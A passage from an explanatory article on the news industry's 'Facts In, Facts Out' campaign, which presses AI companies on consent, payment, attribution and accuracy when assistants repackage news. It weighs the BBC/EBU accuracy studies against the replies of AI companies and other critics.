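# "Facts In, Facts Out": the news industry's campaign for AI transparency

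## The campaign and the organisations behind it

"Facts In, Facts Out" is an international campaign in which news organisations press AI companies to stop distorting journalism. Three international media associations, WAN-IFRA, the EBU and FIPP, launched it on 6 November 2025 and invited anyone who values trustworthy journalism to join (WAN-IFRA, 2025). The campaign concerns AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity that answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. The organisers object that these assistants alter news reports, credit them to the wrong outlet or strip them of context.

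The campaign grew out of an initiative called News Integrity in the Age of AI and took over its programme. According to FIPP's launch notice, *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, supporters endorse five principles covering consent, fair recognition, attribution, plurality and dialogue.

### The three associations

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), best known for the Eurovision Song Contest, is an alliance of public service media. These are broadcasters with a public remit, usually publicly funded, such as the BBC in Britain, ARD in Germany or Yle in Finland. In May 2025 the EBU had 113 members in 56 countries and 31 associates in Asia, Africa, Australasia and the Americas, according to its *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). The members run nearly 2,000 television, radio and online channels and services, and the EBU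 says they reach more than a billion people.

WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, has a network of 3,000 news publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs, and 40 national and regional publishers' associations representing 18,000 publications in 120 countries. FIPP began in France in 1925 as a consortium of magazine publishers who wanted to exchange ideas, and has since admitted other media owners and content creators. It did not publish a membership figure alongside those of its two partners.

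Together, the three organisations cover most of the ways people earn a living from news, but their members do not all have the same thing at stake. When a reader relies on an assistant's answer and never opens the article, a publicly funded broadcaster loses contact with part of its audience. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions and advertising also loses income. Both have reason to object if the answer attributes a false statement to them.

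The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025) repeated the organisers' statement that thousands of public and private media had joined the initiative by May 2025. That number appears to be based on the memberships of the associations that signed, rather than on newsrooms signing individually. Besides the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the signatories at that point were the North American Broadcasters Association, the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (more than 250 members in around 70 countries and regions), Alianza Informativa Latinoamericana (22 television stations) and FIPP, which became a co-organiser only with the November campaign.

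### From the BBC's first test to the launch

The campaign's evidence starts with a BBC test. In December 2024 the broadcaster opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for a month, asked them questions about the news and prompted them to use BBC articles where they could. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then reviewed the answers for accuracy, impartiality and faithfulness to BBC content (Owen, 2025). They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to results the BBC published on 11 February 2025 (*Study: Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants*, Advanced Television, 2025).

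Three months later, on 5 May 2025, the EBU and WAN-IFRA published their demands, the five principles, at the World News Media Congress in Kraków, Poland. They offered the principles as the basis of a code of practice that technology companies and news organisations would work out together. The tone was conciliatory. Delphine Ernotte, the EBU's president, called for collaboration between media, public, policymakers and technology companies, and Ladina Heimgartner, WAN-IFRA's president, wanted them all "at one table".

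By September the campaign's language had become harsher. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, and Vincent Peyrègne, chief executive of WAN-IFRA, wrote an article for World News Day, an annual industry campaign on 28 September that promotes the value of journalism. *You deserve the truth, not AI's interpretation of it* (2025), the version published in the Manila Bulletin on 25 September, described the "sabotage" of news and presented the principles as five "requirements". In *World News Day*, Corbin and Peyrègne warned that without urgent correction AI would destroy the public's ability to trust anything or anyone. They did not reject AI itself, and wrote that many of the organisations they represent use it to translate, detect misinformation and tailor content to individual readers.

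On 22 October 2025, the EBU released a larger study, "News Integrity in AI Assistants", at its News Assembly in Naples. It extended the BBC's test to 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists at those broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The campaign opened 15 days after the study's release and used it as its main evidence.

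The associations published their principles more than five months before the study appeared, so the principles cannot have come from the study. The BBC's own test, whose results came out in February, may have helped to prompt them. Two of the five principles, consent and fair recognition, would still hold if every AI answer were correct, because they concern the right to use news and what that use is worth.

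Many accounts nevertheless date the campaign to January 2026. That date stems from a report for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, whose radio station, Vatican Radio, was a founding member of the EBU. The report, *International media call for transparency from AI companies* (Gisotti, 2026), described the campaign in the present tense and gave no launch date. The Malaysian site Catholic Sabah reprinted it under the date of 10 January 2026. Catholic Connect's *International Media Demand AI Giants to Stop Twisting the News* (2026) is a condensed version that opens with the same date, as if the associations had just issued their appeal, although the campaign was by then two months old.

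Gisotti's report also wrongly dates the BBC/EBU study to June 2025, an error Catholic Connect repeated. The broadcasters were still collecting the assistants' answers in June and published nothing until October. The difference matters somewhat because the companies update their assistants often, and the 45% figure describes the products of late spring 2025.

### What the campaign asks of its supporters

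The launch notice asks media organisations to do five things:

- endorse the five principles and send in their logo for display;
- visit the campaign's website for resources, information and talking points;
- circulate the BBC/EBU study in their networks;
- seek dialogue with regulators and technology partners, and help others to hold it;
- use the hashtag #FactsInFactsOut on social media.

The campaign does not bind AI companies, and it sets no deadline for compliance, no target error rate and no penalty for ignoring it. It relies on the number of organisations that endorse it. Corbin said that if enough do, "we hope the AI companies will address the problem urgently". In the same notice, Peyrègne called the campaign an invitation to collaborate and denied that it was about blame. *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, published by the British trade title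 InPublishing, combined invitation and pressure in its opening, where the consortium "invites" supporters to "demand" a change.

Without a target, the campaign's success is hard to judge. The closest thing to a measure is the EBU's separate work on AI answers to news questions. Along with the October study, the EBU released a toolkit that sets out what makes a good answer and which faults need fixing, and it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The EBU and its members were also pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Enforcement could carry sanctions, but it would depend on the regulators rather than on how many organisations support the campaign.

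### How news reaches an assistant

Every assistant is built on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. News can reach the model by two routes, and much of the dispute depends on the difference between them.

One route is training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, often including news articles, before anyone uses it. The developer runs the text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Afterwards the model cannot consult the articles themselves. It retains patterns of language, many facts and occasionally whole passages, but nothing from after the developer finished gathering the text. A model that relies on training alone can therefore name an office-holder who has since left office.

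The other route is retrieval, which means fetching pages when someone asks a question so that the model can use them in its answer. A BBC research paper, *Audience use and perceptions of AI assistants for news*, gives the example of a user who asks for the latest on the war in Ukraine. The assistant searches and takes in content from a range of publishers, which may include established outlets, small specialist sites and individual commentators. It then writes its own summary. The search may turn up a poor or outdated page, and the model may misread a good one or attribute a statement to the wrong source.

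Both routes depend on crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them for search, training or retrieval. Publishers often call this copying "scraping", and the EBU's podcast Eurovision News Spotlight titled its episode on the campaign *Scraped and stripped*. A publisher can ask particular crawlers to stay away by posting a file on its site, but their operators can ignore the request.

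What the campaign can reasonably ask for depends on whether an assistant retrieved an article or was trained on it. After retrieval, the assistant can link to a particular page, so showing the source is at least practicable. Training usually leaves no record that ties a sentence in an answer to one article among billions of documents. A publisher who withdraws permission can also keep an assistant from fetching future articles, if the company complies, but removing what a finished model has already learned is far harder. The campaign's slogan does not distinguish between retrieval and training. Peyrègne said, in the statement that Gisotti quoted, that if "AI assistants ingest facts published by trusted news providers", facts must come out at the other end.

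### How many people get news this way

The best international figures come from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The 2026 edition is based on an online poll of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported in June that the share who use AI chatbots for news weekly rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

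Nine people in ten do not yet use AI platforms for news even once a week, although these are described in the launch notice as "already many people's go-to gateways to news". The growth in use came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette (2026) noted that use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Weekly use is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who look at the news once a day, so for now most people who use assistants for news have other sources to compare them with.

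However, the 10% covers only standalone chatbots. It leaves out people who read AI-written summaries at the top of search results. The Reuters Institute found that Google restricts these summaries in Britain for searches squarely about the latest news, but shows them for background questions on the same events.

Surveys of AI use that are not limited to news give much higher figures. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a newer survey in nine countries, asked about information of every kind. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reported from it that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year before. The 2025 edition covered six countries, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. In the 2026 survey, 20% had seen an AI news summary in bullet points during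 the past week, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, but news sites also produce summaries in that format. In Britain, 54% of adults use AI tools for any purpose and 85% use mainstream media for news, according to the trade outlet IBC's report on a 2026 survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

In the June report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news had asked follow-up questions about a story, 35% had asked for the latest news and 33% had asked the chatbot to judge whether a news source was reliable. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

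## What the media groups demand and why

The five principles have two official wordings. The EBU and WAN-IFRA published the first in May 2025 as a proposal for a joint code of practice. The second came out with the campaign in November 2025, when FIPP listed the principles as things AI developers "must respect" so that their tools do not damage the integrity of news. Corbin and Peyrègne restated the principles more bluntly in their World News Day article of September 2025, which helps clarify the official wordings where they are vague.

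Slightly shortened, the official wordings compare as follows:

| Principle | May 2025 | November 2025 | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Generative AI models and tools may use news content only if its originator authorises it | "No consent – no content": AI tools may use news content only if its originator authorises it | Training and retrieval |
| Fair recognition | Third parties that benefit from up-to-date, high-quality news must fairly recognise its value | Third parties that use trusted news must recognise its value | Training and retrieval |
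| Attribution | The news source underlying AI-generated material must be "apparent and accessible to citizens" | The source behind any AI-generated content must be "visible and verifiable" | Finished answer |
| Plurality | Drawing on the plurality of the news media will bring AI tools significant benefits | AI systems should reflect the diversity of the world's news media | Mainly retrieval and the finished answer |
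| Dialogue | The associations invite technology companies into a formal dialogue on standards | Technology companies must engage openly with media organisations to develop shared standards | None directly |

### Consent

To comply, a company would need a publisher's permission before training a model on an article or having its crawler fetch the page to answer a question. The May wording, "models and tools", covered both uses. In September, Corbin and Peyrègne applied the principle to training and described scraping without permission as "theft". The November wording mentions only "AI tools", which presumably includes the models inside them, though a company could argue otherwise. It also lacks the word "generative", so the principle may extend beyond chatbots, perhaps to an ordinary search engine that uses AI to rank pages.

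The consent principle requires AI companies to get permission before using a publisher's content, which is more than OpenAI offers. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, the company said it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content in its responses. Under that policy, ChatGPT can use a publisher's content unless the publisher opts out.

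Both wordings leave open what a company should do about models it has already trained on news without asking, and who counts as the originator. A newspaper that prints a news agency's report did not originate it, so the newspaper's permission might not be enough.

### Fair recognition

Neither official wording mentions money, but Corbin and Peyrègne said that AI tools that benefit from journalism "must compensate its creators fairly and in good faith". Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, a write-up of a conference session with two EBU staff and a Radio France news executive, also restated the principle as a call to "recognize and compensate" good journalism. The natural reading is therefore that the principle calls for payment, though a company could still argue that a prominent link, or the readers it brings, is enough recognition.

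The changes between May and November are small and mostly favour publishers. The duty now arises when someone else uses the news, rather than when they benefit from it, so a company that loses money on its assistant could not argue that it had gained nothing. "Trusted" news has replaced "up-to-date, high-quality" news, with no indication of who decides which outlets qualify. The principle includes no rate or method for calculating one, so to comply, a company would have to negotiate with each publisher or with a body that represents many of them.

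### Attribution and accuracy

This principle comes closest to the campaign's name, and its first word in both versions is "accuracy". But the obligation it sets out concerns only the source, so a company could satisfy it with an answer that links to the right article and misreports it. Readers who followed the link could at least discover the mistake, and the change from "accessible" to "verifiable" strengthens that protection. The November version also adds provenance, meaning a checkable record of where content came from and what was done to it. Corbin and Peyrègne had asked that readers be told if the information differs from the original, which would be more useful to someone in a hurry.

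In practice, a company would have to link each statement to a page that supports it, which it can do for pages the assistant has retrieved. But the November wording covers "any" AI-generated content, including sentences a model writes from training alone. A company that took the wording literally would have to stop its assistant from answering news questions without retrieving sources.

The foreword to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) makes more exact demands. In it, Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, and Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director-general, asked AI developers to reduce errors rapidly, publish their results regularly for each language and market, and do more to warn users that answers may be wrong. They also wanted citations in an agreed format with prominent links. These requests are more specific about accuracy than the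 principles are, but they too include no target.

### Plurality

In May the associations promoted a wide range of news sources as a way to make AI products better. By November they expected AI companies to provide that range, though this is the only one of the five principles that uses "should" rather than "must". To meet it, a company would have to examine which outlets its assistant draws on and broaden the selection if it is too narrow. The associations do not specify whether diversity means a spread of countries, languages, owners or political views, so no one could say when a company had done enough.

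Plurality can also conflict with consent. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, reported in *Revealed* that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. Roa Powell, a senior research fellow there, called it a warning sign that the country's most trusted news source "can disappear entirely from AI answers". Yet the BBC had chosen not to let ChatGPT use its content. By respecting that choice, OpenAI met the campaign's demand for consent but moved further from meeting its demand for plurality.

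### Dialogue

The tone changed most clearly in this principle. In May the associations invited technology companies to talk, and in November they said the companies "must engage openly". The campaign as a whole hardened less than this change suggests, because the principles on consent, fair recognition and attribution had used "must" from the beginning. Corbin also still invited the companies to a "meaningful dialogue" in the launch text that InPublishing carried.

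This is the easiest of the five demands to meet, at least in part. According to Archer and De Tender, the EBU was already talking to large technology companies on behalf of its members in October 2025. Developing shared standards would be harder for the companies, because they would have to give news organisations a say in how their products handle news.

### The argument from trust

The campaigners justify these demands mainly by what they expect to happen to public trust. Their statements do not set the argument out in steps, but together they amount to this:

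1. People increasingly get news through AI assistants.
2. Assistants alter the news they pass on.
3. Readers blame the news outlet for errors, as well as the AI company.
4. Trust in journalism therefore falls.
5. Without a trusted account of events, citizens cannot make informed choices, and democracy suffers.

The Reuters Institute's surveys and the BBC/EBU study provide direct evidence for the first two steps, although the use of assistants for news, while growing, is still low.

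The evidence about blame and trust comes from a survey of UK adults that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the BBC, which published it alongside the October 2025 study. According to the EBU and BBC's summary, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. Respondents held both AI providers and news brands responsible for errors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported from the BBC's research that people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible.

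A news outlet can be blamed for a chatbot's errors. For the October study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and instructed it to use Radio France sources. Gemini drew on a satirical Radio France programme and presented the jokes as fact. The broadcaster's reviewer objected that the chatbot was spreading false information in Radio France's name.

The 42% figure only partly supports the campaigners' argument. It records what people in one country expected they would do, and they may react differently to a real error. Most respondents did not say that they would trust the source less. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* notes that people also blame government and regulators, so it is unclear how much of the damage falls on the outlet. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate ten-minute online survey of 2,000 people in the UK for the BBC, found that the public holds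 media brands directly responsible even though 63% look to government and independent regulators for governance. That research covered attitudes to AI in the media more broadly, so it offers little evidence about who gets the blame when an outside company's chatbot garbles a report.

The survey's two main results are also in tension. Readers can blame an outlet only for errors they notice, and those who completely trust AI summaries have little reason to check them. These readers are more likely to end up with a false belief than to lose trust in the outlet. Corbin and Peyrègne made this point when they argued that inaccuracies in repackaged news may be more pernicious than glaring deepfakes because they are subtle and plausible. The case is stronger when it includes both harms, since lost trust and false beliefs are both bad for public debate.

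As evidence of an actual fall in trust, the campaigners have pointed to parallel trends. The EBU took part in a side event at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In covering the event, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited together the Digital News Report's findings that trust in news had fallen to 37%, the lowest since 2015, and that more people were using chatbots for news. These findings do not show that one trend caused the other. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare those who use assistants for news with those who do not.

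The media groups' argument ends with the claim that distrust damages democracy. Corbin and Peyrègne wrote that mistrust fuels conspiracy theories, polarisation and disengagement, and that a society with no common understanding of what is true cannot make informed choices. Barbara Massing, director general of the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), was more guarded, saying in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that AI "could, potentially" undermine confidence in information and ultimately in democracy. Neither statement included evidence that AI assistants have had this effect anywhere, though the idea is plausible and has long been used to argue for a free press.

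Luis Jiménez, who heads business development at Eurovision News, the EBU's news service, gave a different explanation in Geneva. He argued that AI companies place themselves between newsrooms and audiences, so people no longer see the bylines and editorial principles through which journalists account for their work. On this view, assistants would weaken trust even if every answer were correct.

Jiménez's remedy would be to make the source more visible. But if the Ipsos respondents predicted their own reactions correctly, readers may also blame a visible source for errors. Attribution without accuracy could therefore leave a news outlet worse off than no attribution, which is a good reason for the campaign to demand both.

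### Why the campaign also demands permission and payment

The slogan is about accuracy, but the demands for consent and fair recognition are about rights and payment. The campaigners have complained about both from the start. The EBU (2025) said its news community had spent months on a code of practice because disinformation was spreading and because others were "plundering" what journalists and authors had created.

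The campaigners link them mainly because of cost. Reporters have to find and check facts before any assistant can repeat them, so if newsrooms shrink, assistants will have fewer facts to draw on. Corbin and Peyrègne described this reporting as expensive to produce and vital to society. Massing argued that without proper attribution, publishers lose the ability to produce fact-checked journalism, while technology companies make billions from the content.

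Archer and De Tender also wanted publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their work. They called unauthorised use a widespread problem that errors make worse. A publisher with a real power to refuse could make accuracy a condition of access, and could withdraw if an assistant kept attributing false statements to it.

A sceptic could argue that the campaign puts separate interests under one slogan. Permission and payment are neither necessary nor sufficient for an assistant to report an article accurately. The BBC opened its website to the assistants for its first test, and its journalists still found significant issues in half of the answers. Letting publishers refuse access could also keep facts out, because assistants that lose careful reporting may turn to worse sources.

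The reply is largely right about accuracy in the short run. Payment may help sustain reporting, but it does not improve a model's summaries. The arguments for payment are fairness and the long-term funding of news. Because the campaign asks supporters to endorse all five principles together, a charity or university that cares only about accurate answers also endorses the publishers' commercial claim. The combination also lets AI companies sign licensing deals with a few large publishers and present this as cooperation without reducing errors.

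### Broadcasters and publishers

Delphine Ernotte, president of the EBU, and Ladina Heimgartner, president of WAN-IFRA, presented the principles in May 2025. Ernotte runs France Télévisions, a public broadcaster, and Heimgartner heads Ringier Media, a commercial publisher. Public broadcasters and commercial publishers both want accurate answers with clear sources, but they differ on what else AI companies should provide.

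Public broadcasters have a duty to reach the whole population, so they want AI assistants to use their work and display it prominently. In the foreword they wrote on behalf of broadcasters, Archer and De Tender ask policymakers to consider the "prominence and findability" of public service content, but they do not call for payment. The EBU went further in Geneva, where it wanted the UN dialogue to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" within national AI governance frameworks, according to Advanced Television. This may be good policy where broadcasters are independent and widely trusted, but it would give the EBU's members a privileged position that a newspaper could not share.

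Commercial publishers benefit from prominence if it brings paying readers. Otherwise, they need the AI company to pay them. City AM noted that some publishers, including the Guardian, have licensing agreements with AI firms, while others have tried to block access. Publishers with agreements have already negotiated consent and payment. Those too small to attract an offer have more reason to want common rules, and Corbin and Peyrègne named local, regional and independent media as particular victims of scraping.

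Some public broadcasters care about revenue as well as reach. DW receives public money, yet Massing wants creators to have a "fair share" of the returns from their content. The BBC has threatened Perplexity with legal action over unauthorised use of its reporting. But withholding content has a drawback for a public broadcaster that a subscription newspaper may not face. The newspaper protects something it sells when it keeps its articles out of ChatGPT, whereas when the BBC does so, people who have already paid for its journalism through the licence fee no longer find it in a place where some of them look for news.

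These differences may explain why "fair recognition" is still loosely defined. Broadcasters can take it to mean prominence and publishers can take it to mean payment, so both can sign up to it. The plurality principle is harder for them to agree on. If regulators told AI companies to favour public service media as trust anchors, other outlets would probably appear less often, although the campaign wants assistants to reflect the diversity of the news media. IPPR has proposed public funding for a BBC-led AI news service and also wants AI companies to pay fairly for the news they use. That offers something to both groups, but commercial publishers could reasonably see the new service as another publicly funded competitor.

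## What AI companies and other critics answer

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, which make the four assistants the broadcasters tested, do not appear to have replied publicly to "Facts In, Facts Out". Their position has to be inferred from their short statements about the BBC and EBU research and from what they have told governments about copyright. Critics with no stake in the companies make some of the better arguments against the campaign.

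### What the companies have said about news accuracy

Only OpenAI responded immediately to the BBC's first test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says companies ‘playing with fire’ as AI chatbots fail* (2025). A spokesperson said the company had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate, and that publishers could control how they appear in ChatGPT's search results through robots.txt, a file of instructions to web crawlers. OpenAI also told the BBC that it was helping 300 million weekly users find good content "through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", as quoted in DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). OpenAI did not dispute the BBC's results or promise better ones in either statement.

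The companies said even less about the larger study. None of the four immediately answered a request for comment, according to Al Jazeera's *AI models misrepresent news events nearly half the time, study says* (2025). Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) cited earlier statements instead. Google had said on its Gemini website that it welcomed feedback, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to solve hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates as if they were true. The lack of an immediate reply is weak evidence of indifference, since reporters often allow only a few hours for a response.

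Perplexity's earlier claim that one of its "Deep Research" modes was 93.9% accurate comes closest to a rebuttal. That score comes from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with a single correct answer, such as a name or a date. The broadcasters tested free default versions on news questions and also graded sourcing and context, so both figures could be right.

Microsoft has since moved closer to one of the broadcasters' requests. The chief executive of its AI division told the BBC there was broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors who report to outsiders, according to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. He was talking about the safety of AI systems in general, not replying to the broadcasters. If auditors also checked news answers, they could supply the regular results that Archer and De Tender asked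 for in their foreword.

### Errors as a known and shrinking problem

AI companies say they know their models make mistakes and that newer versions make fewer. The EBU and BBC acknowledged progress in some areas since the BBC's first test, but still concluded that assistants were not a reliable way to get news.

Some later tests favour the companies. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact assessed several chatbots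 on 22 questions, some about contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. It found many accurate answers, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the sensitive questions. Some still gave outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Startbase's *AI lies!*, a commentary on a German site for startups, goes further and blames the test. It argues that free versions may give out-of-date answers because they do not always search the web, which costs the companies money. It compares the broadcasters' complaint to criticising an October 2024 issue of Der Spiegel for containing no news from 2025. It also argues that a model cannot trace a fact to its source, just as most people cannot remember where they first heard the name of Germany's first chancellor. The commentary attributes many of the faults to user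 error and recommends teaching people how the tools work.

The point about sources is sound for answers an assistant writes from training alone. The magazine comparison is weaker, because an old issue has its date on the cover, while an assistant may name a former chancellor as if he were still in office. Asking a question in the version a company offers by default is also hard to call user error. Paying did not necessarily help either, since premium chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones in a March 2025 test of eight AI search tools published by Columbia Journalism Review.

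The campaigners reply that progress is too slow and that the companies "have not prioritised this issue", as Archer and De Tender put it. They can also point to a 2026 test with worse results, in which Forum AI, a firm that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is consistent with NPR's result, since a chatbot can reject known propaganda and still get an election date wrong. The same outside testers would have to put comparable questions to successive versions of the chatbots to find out whether the problem is shrinking, and how fast.

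### Links, readers and payment

In its remark about 300 million users, OpenAI also argues that assistants help publishers. An answer with links can introduce readers to an outlet they would never have looked for. Licensing agreements also bring some publishers money, and those who dislike the arrangement can refuse it. VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, currently restricts assistants' access to its news and took the October study as confirmation that it was right. An AI company could cite VRT as proof that publishers already have a choice.

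Publishers answer that few readers follow the links. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, published Ipsos survey research on this in July 2026. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview (the summary above the results) and 37% for AI Mode (Google's more conversational search). An AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through to a source. The AOP also found that referral traffic to premium UK publishers fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025.

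The AOP has an obvious interest in these results, and people may not click what they say they would. Its figures are still more relevant than OpenAI's, which count ChatGPT's users but not how many of them reach a publisher. However, the AOP's figures leave out readers who would never have visited the site anyway. The net effect, which is the number of visits that assistants bring to publishers minus the number they replace, is unknown.

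Columbia Journalism Review found that licensing deals did not guarantee that chatbots would cite the publisher correctly.

### Learning from published text without permission

The companies' case against having to ask permission is much more developed than their statements on accuracy. In March 2025, in proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI argued that training is fair use because its models learn patterns from works and are not meant to reproduce them. Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI added that if American developers lost this freedom while Chinese developers kept theirs, the United States would lose its lead in AI. Google told the White House the same month that exceptions to copyright let developers use publicly available material without much harm to its owners and without long, unpredictable negotiations.

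AI companies argue that if a person can learn from an article without a licence, a machine should not need one either. News suits this argument in one respect, because copyright protects the way a reporter writes a story but not the facts in it. Anyone may read in a newspaper that a minister has resigned and tell other people.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive already lets publishers opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. Research organisations may mine material they can lawfully access despite an opt-out. "No consent – no content" would reverse the general rule by requiring companies to ask permission first.

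Corbin and Peyrègne replied that taking news without permission is theft. Campaigners can accept that nobody owns a fact and still object when a company copies millions of complete articles to build a competing product. They can also object that opting out does not always work, because several chatbots in the Columbia Journalism Review test seemed to bypass publishers' instructions to crawlers.

The comparison with a human reader fits training better than retrieval. An assistant that fetches and summarises this morning's article may leave the user with no reason to open the page. How often that happens matters legally as well as commercially, because American judges consider a use's effect on the market for the original when deciding whether the use is fair.

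### Libraries, researchers and the open web

Some opponents of a general consent rule are also wary of the big AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in February 2025 that compulsory licences for training would entrench those companies, which can afford fees that startups and universities often cannot. The Library Copyright Alliance, which speaks for major American library associations, has held since 2023 that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use and that existing law is adequate. Libraries care partly because scholars rely on the same freedom to copy when they search large collections for patterns, such as how a word or an idea spread.

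Some evidence suggests that refusals aimed at AI companies also affect other people. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the instructions to crawlers on 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The researchers warned that the restrictions would hamper academic and non-commercial work as well as commercial AI.

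The campaign's wording is open to this objection because neither version of the consent principle exempts research, libraries or small developers. Taken literally, the principle would require a university team to get permission before using news articles to train a tool that detects disinformation. The team could not hire people to negotiate with thousands of publications, as a large company could.

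The campaigners' best reply is that if local papers cannot stop others from taking their work, they may put it behind a paywall or close, and the open web would shrink anyway. An exemption for non-commercial research would meet much of the objection at little cost to publishers. Small commercial developers are harder to accommodate, and much depends on whether publishers could offer them a collective licence that is cheap and quick to obtain.

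### Usefulness and the freedom to choose

People are also choosing these tools. An Ofcom survey found that one in five people in Britain now use AI to access news, although the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Users can ask an assistant to explain a term or go over the background to a story, which they cannot ask of a printed article. Adults already choose partisan newspapers and careless websites, and few people think an industry association should stop them.

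This argument also questions the broadcasters' standard for judging assistants. They compare an answer with what an expert journalist would accept, but the user's alternative may be a page of search results, a social media feed or no news at all. In NPR's test, the chatbots did better than the search engines. An assistant that makes mistakes could still leave some people better informed than they would be without it.

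The campaigners would say that people cannot freely accept a risk they do not know about. In the AOP's research, Reeves sees users settling for convenient, plausible answers, which harms the publishers whose reporting those answers draw on. He also argues in a companion article, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), that assistants get their credibility from those publishers. Even if users accept the risk for themselves, they cannot accept it for an outlet that is blamed for a false statement it never made.

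The dispute turns on whether assistants leave the public better or worse informed overall, which error rates alone cannot show.

### The campaigners' own interest

The organisations behind the campaign compete with AI assistants for the public's attention, and they supplied the questions and the judges for the study they rely on. Startbase complained that German broadcasters covered the results with some relish and without examining the test, and that their representatives seemed pleased to have academic support for their interests. It quoted Florian Hager, chairman of ARD, who said the study supported ARD's position and that the broadcaster was seeking "good cooperation models that enable regulated access to our content".

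The EBU's request that regulators make public service content prominent strengthens the charge. Publishers are also organising separately over payment. In October 2026 the New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 organisations to join SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI firms use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). A finding that assistants mishandle news helps publishers argue for both prominence and payment.

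The campaigners are open about these aims. Journalists are also well placed to notice when an assistant has garbled their own reports, and DW notes that the reviewers did not know which assistant had written each answer. This guarded against favouritism among the four companies, but not against a general dislike of AI. Taking part did not stop NPR, one of the 22 participants, from publishing a propaganda test ten months later in which chatbots did well.

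Readers have reason to check a result when the people who produced it have an interest in the outcome, but that interest does not make the result wrong. A direct check would be to have qualified reviewers who work for neither a news organisation nor an AI company assess the same answers, and see whether they find as many significant issues.

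## What the BBC and EBU study found

The BBC/EBU study, the campaign's main evidence, used a method that the BBC had first tried alone in December 2024.

### The BBC's first test

The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. Its journalists rated 362 answers on seven criteria: accuracy, attribution, impartiality, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation, context and the treatment of BBC content. Editorialisation means adding words that imply a point of view the source did not express.

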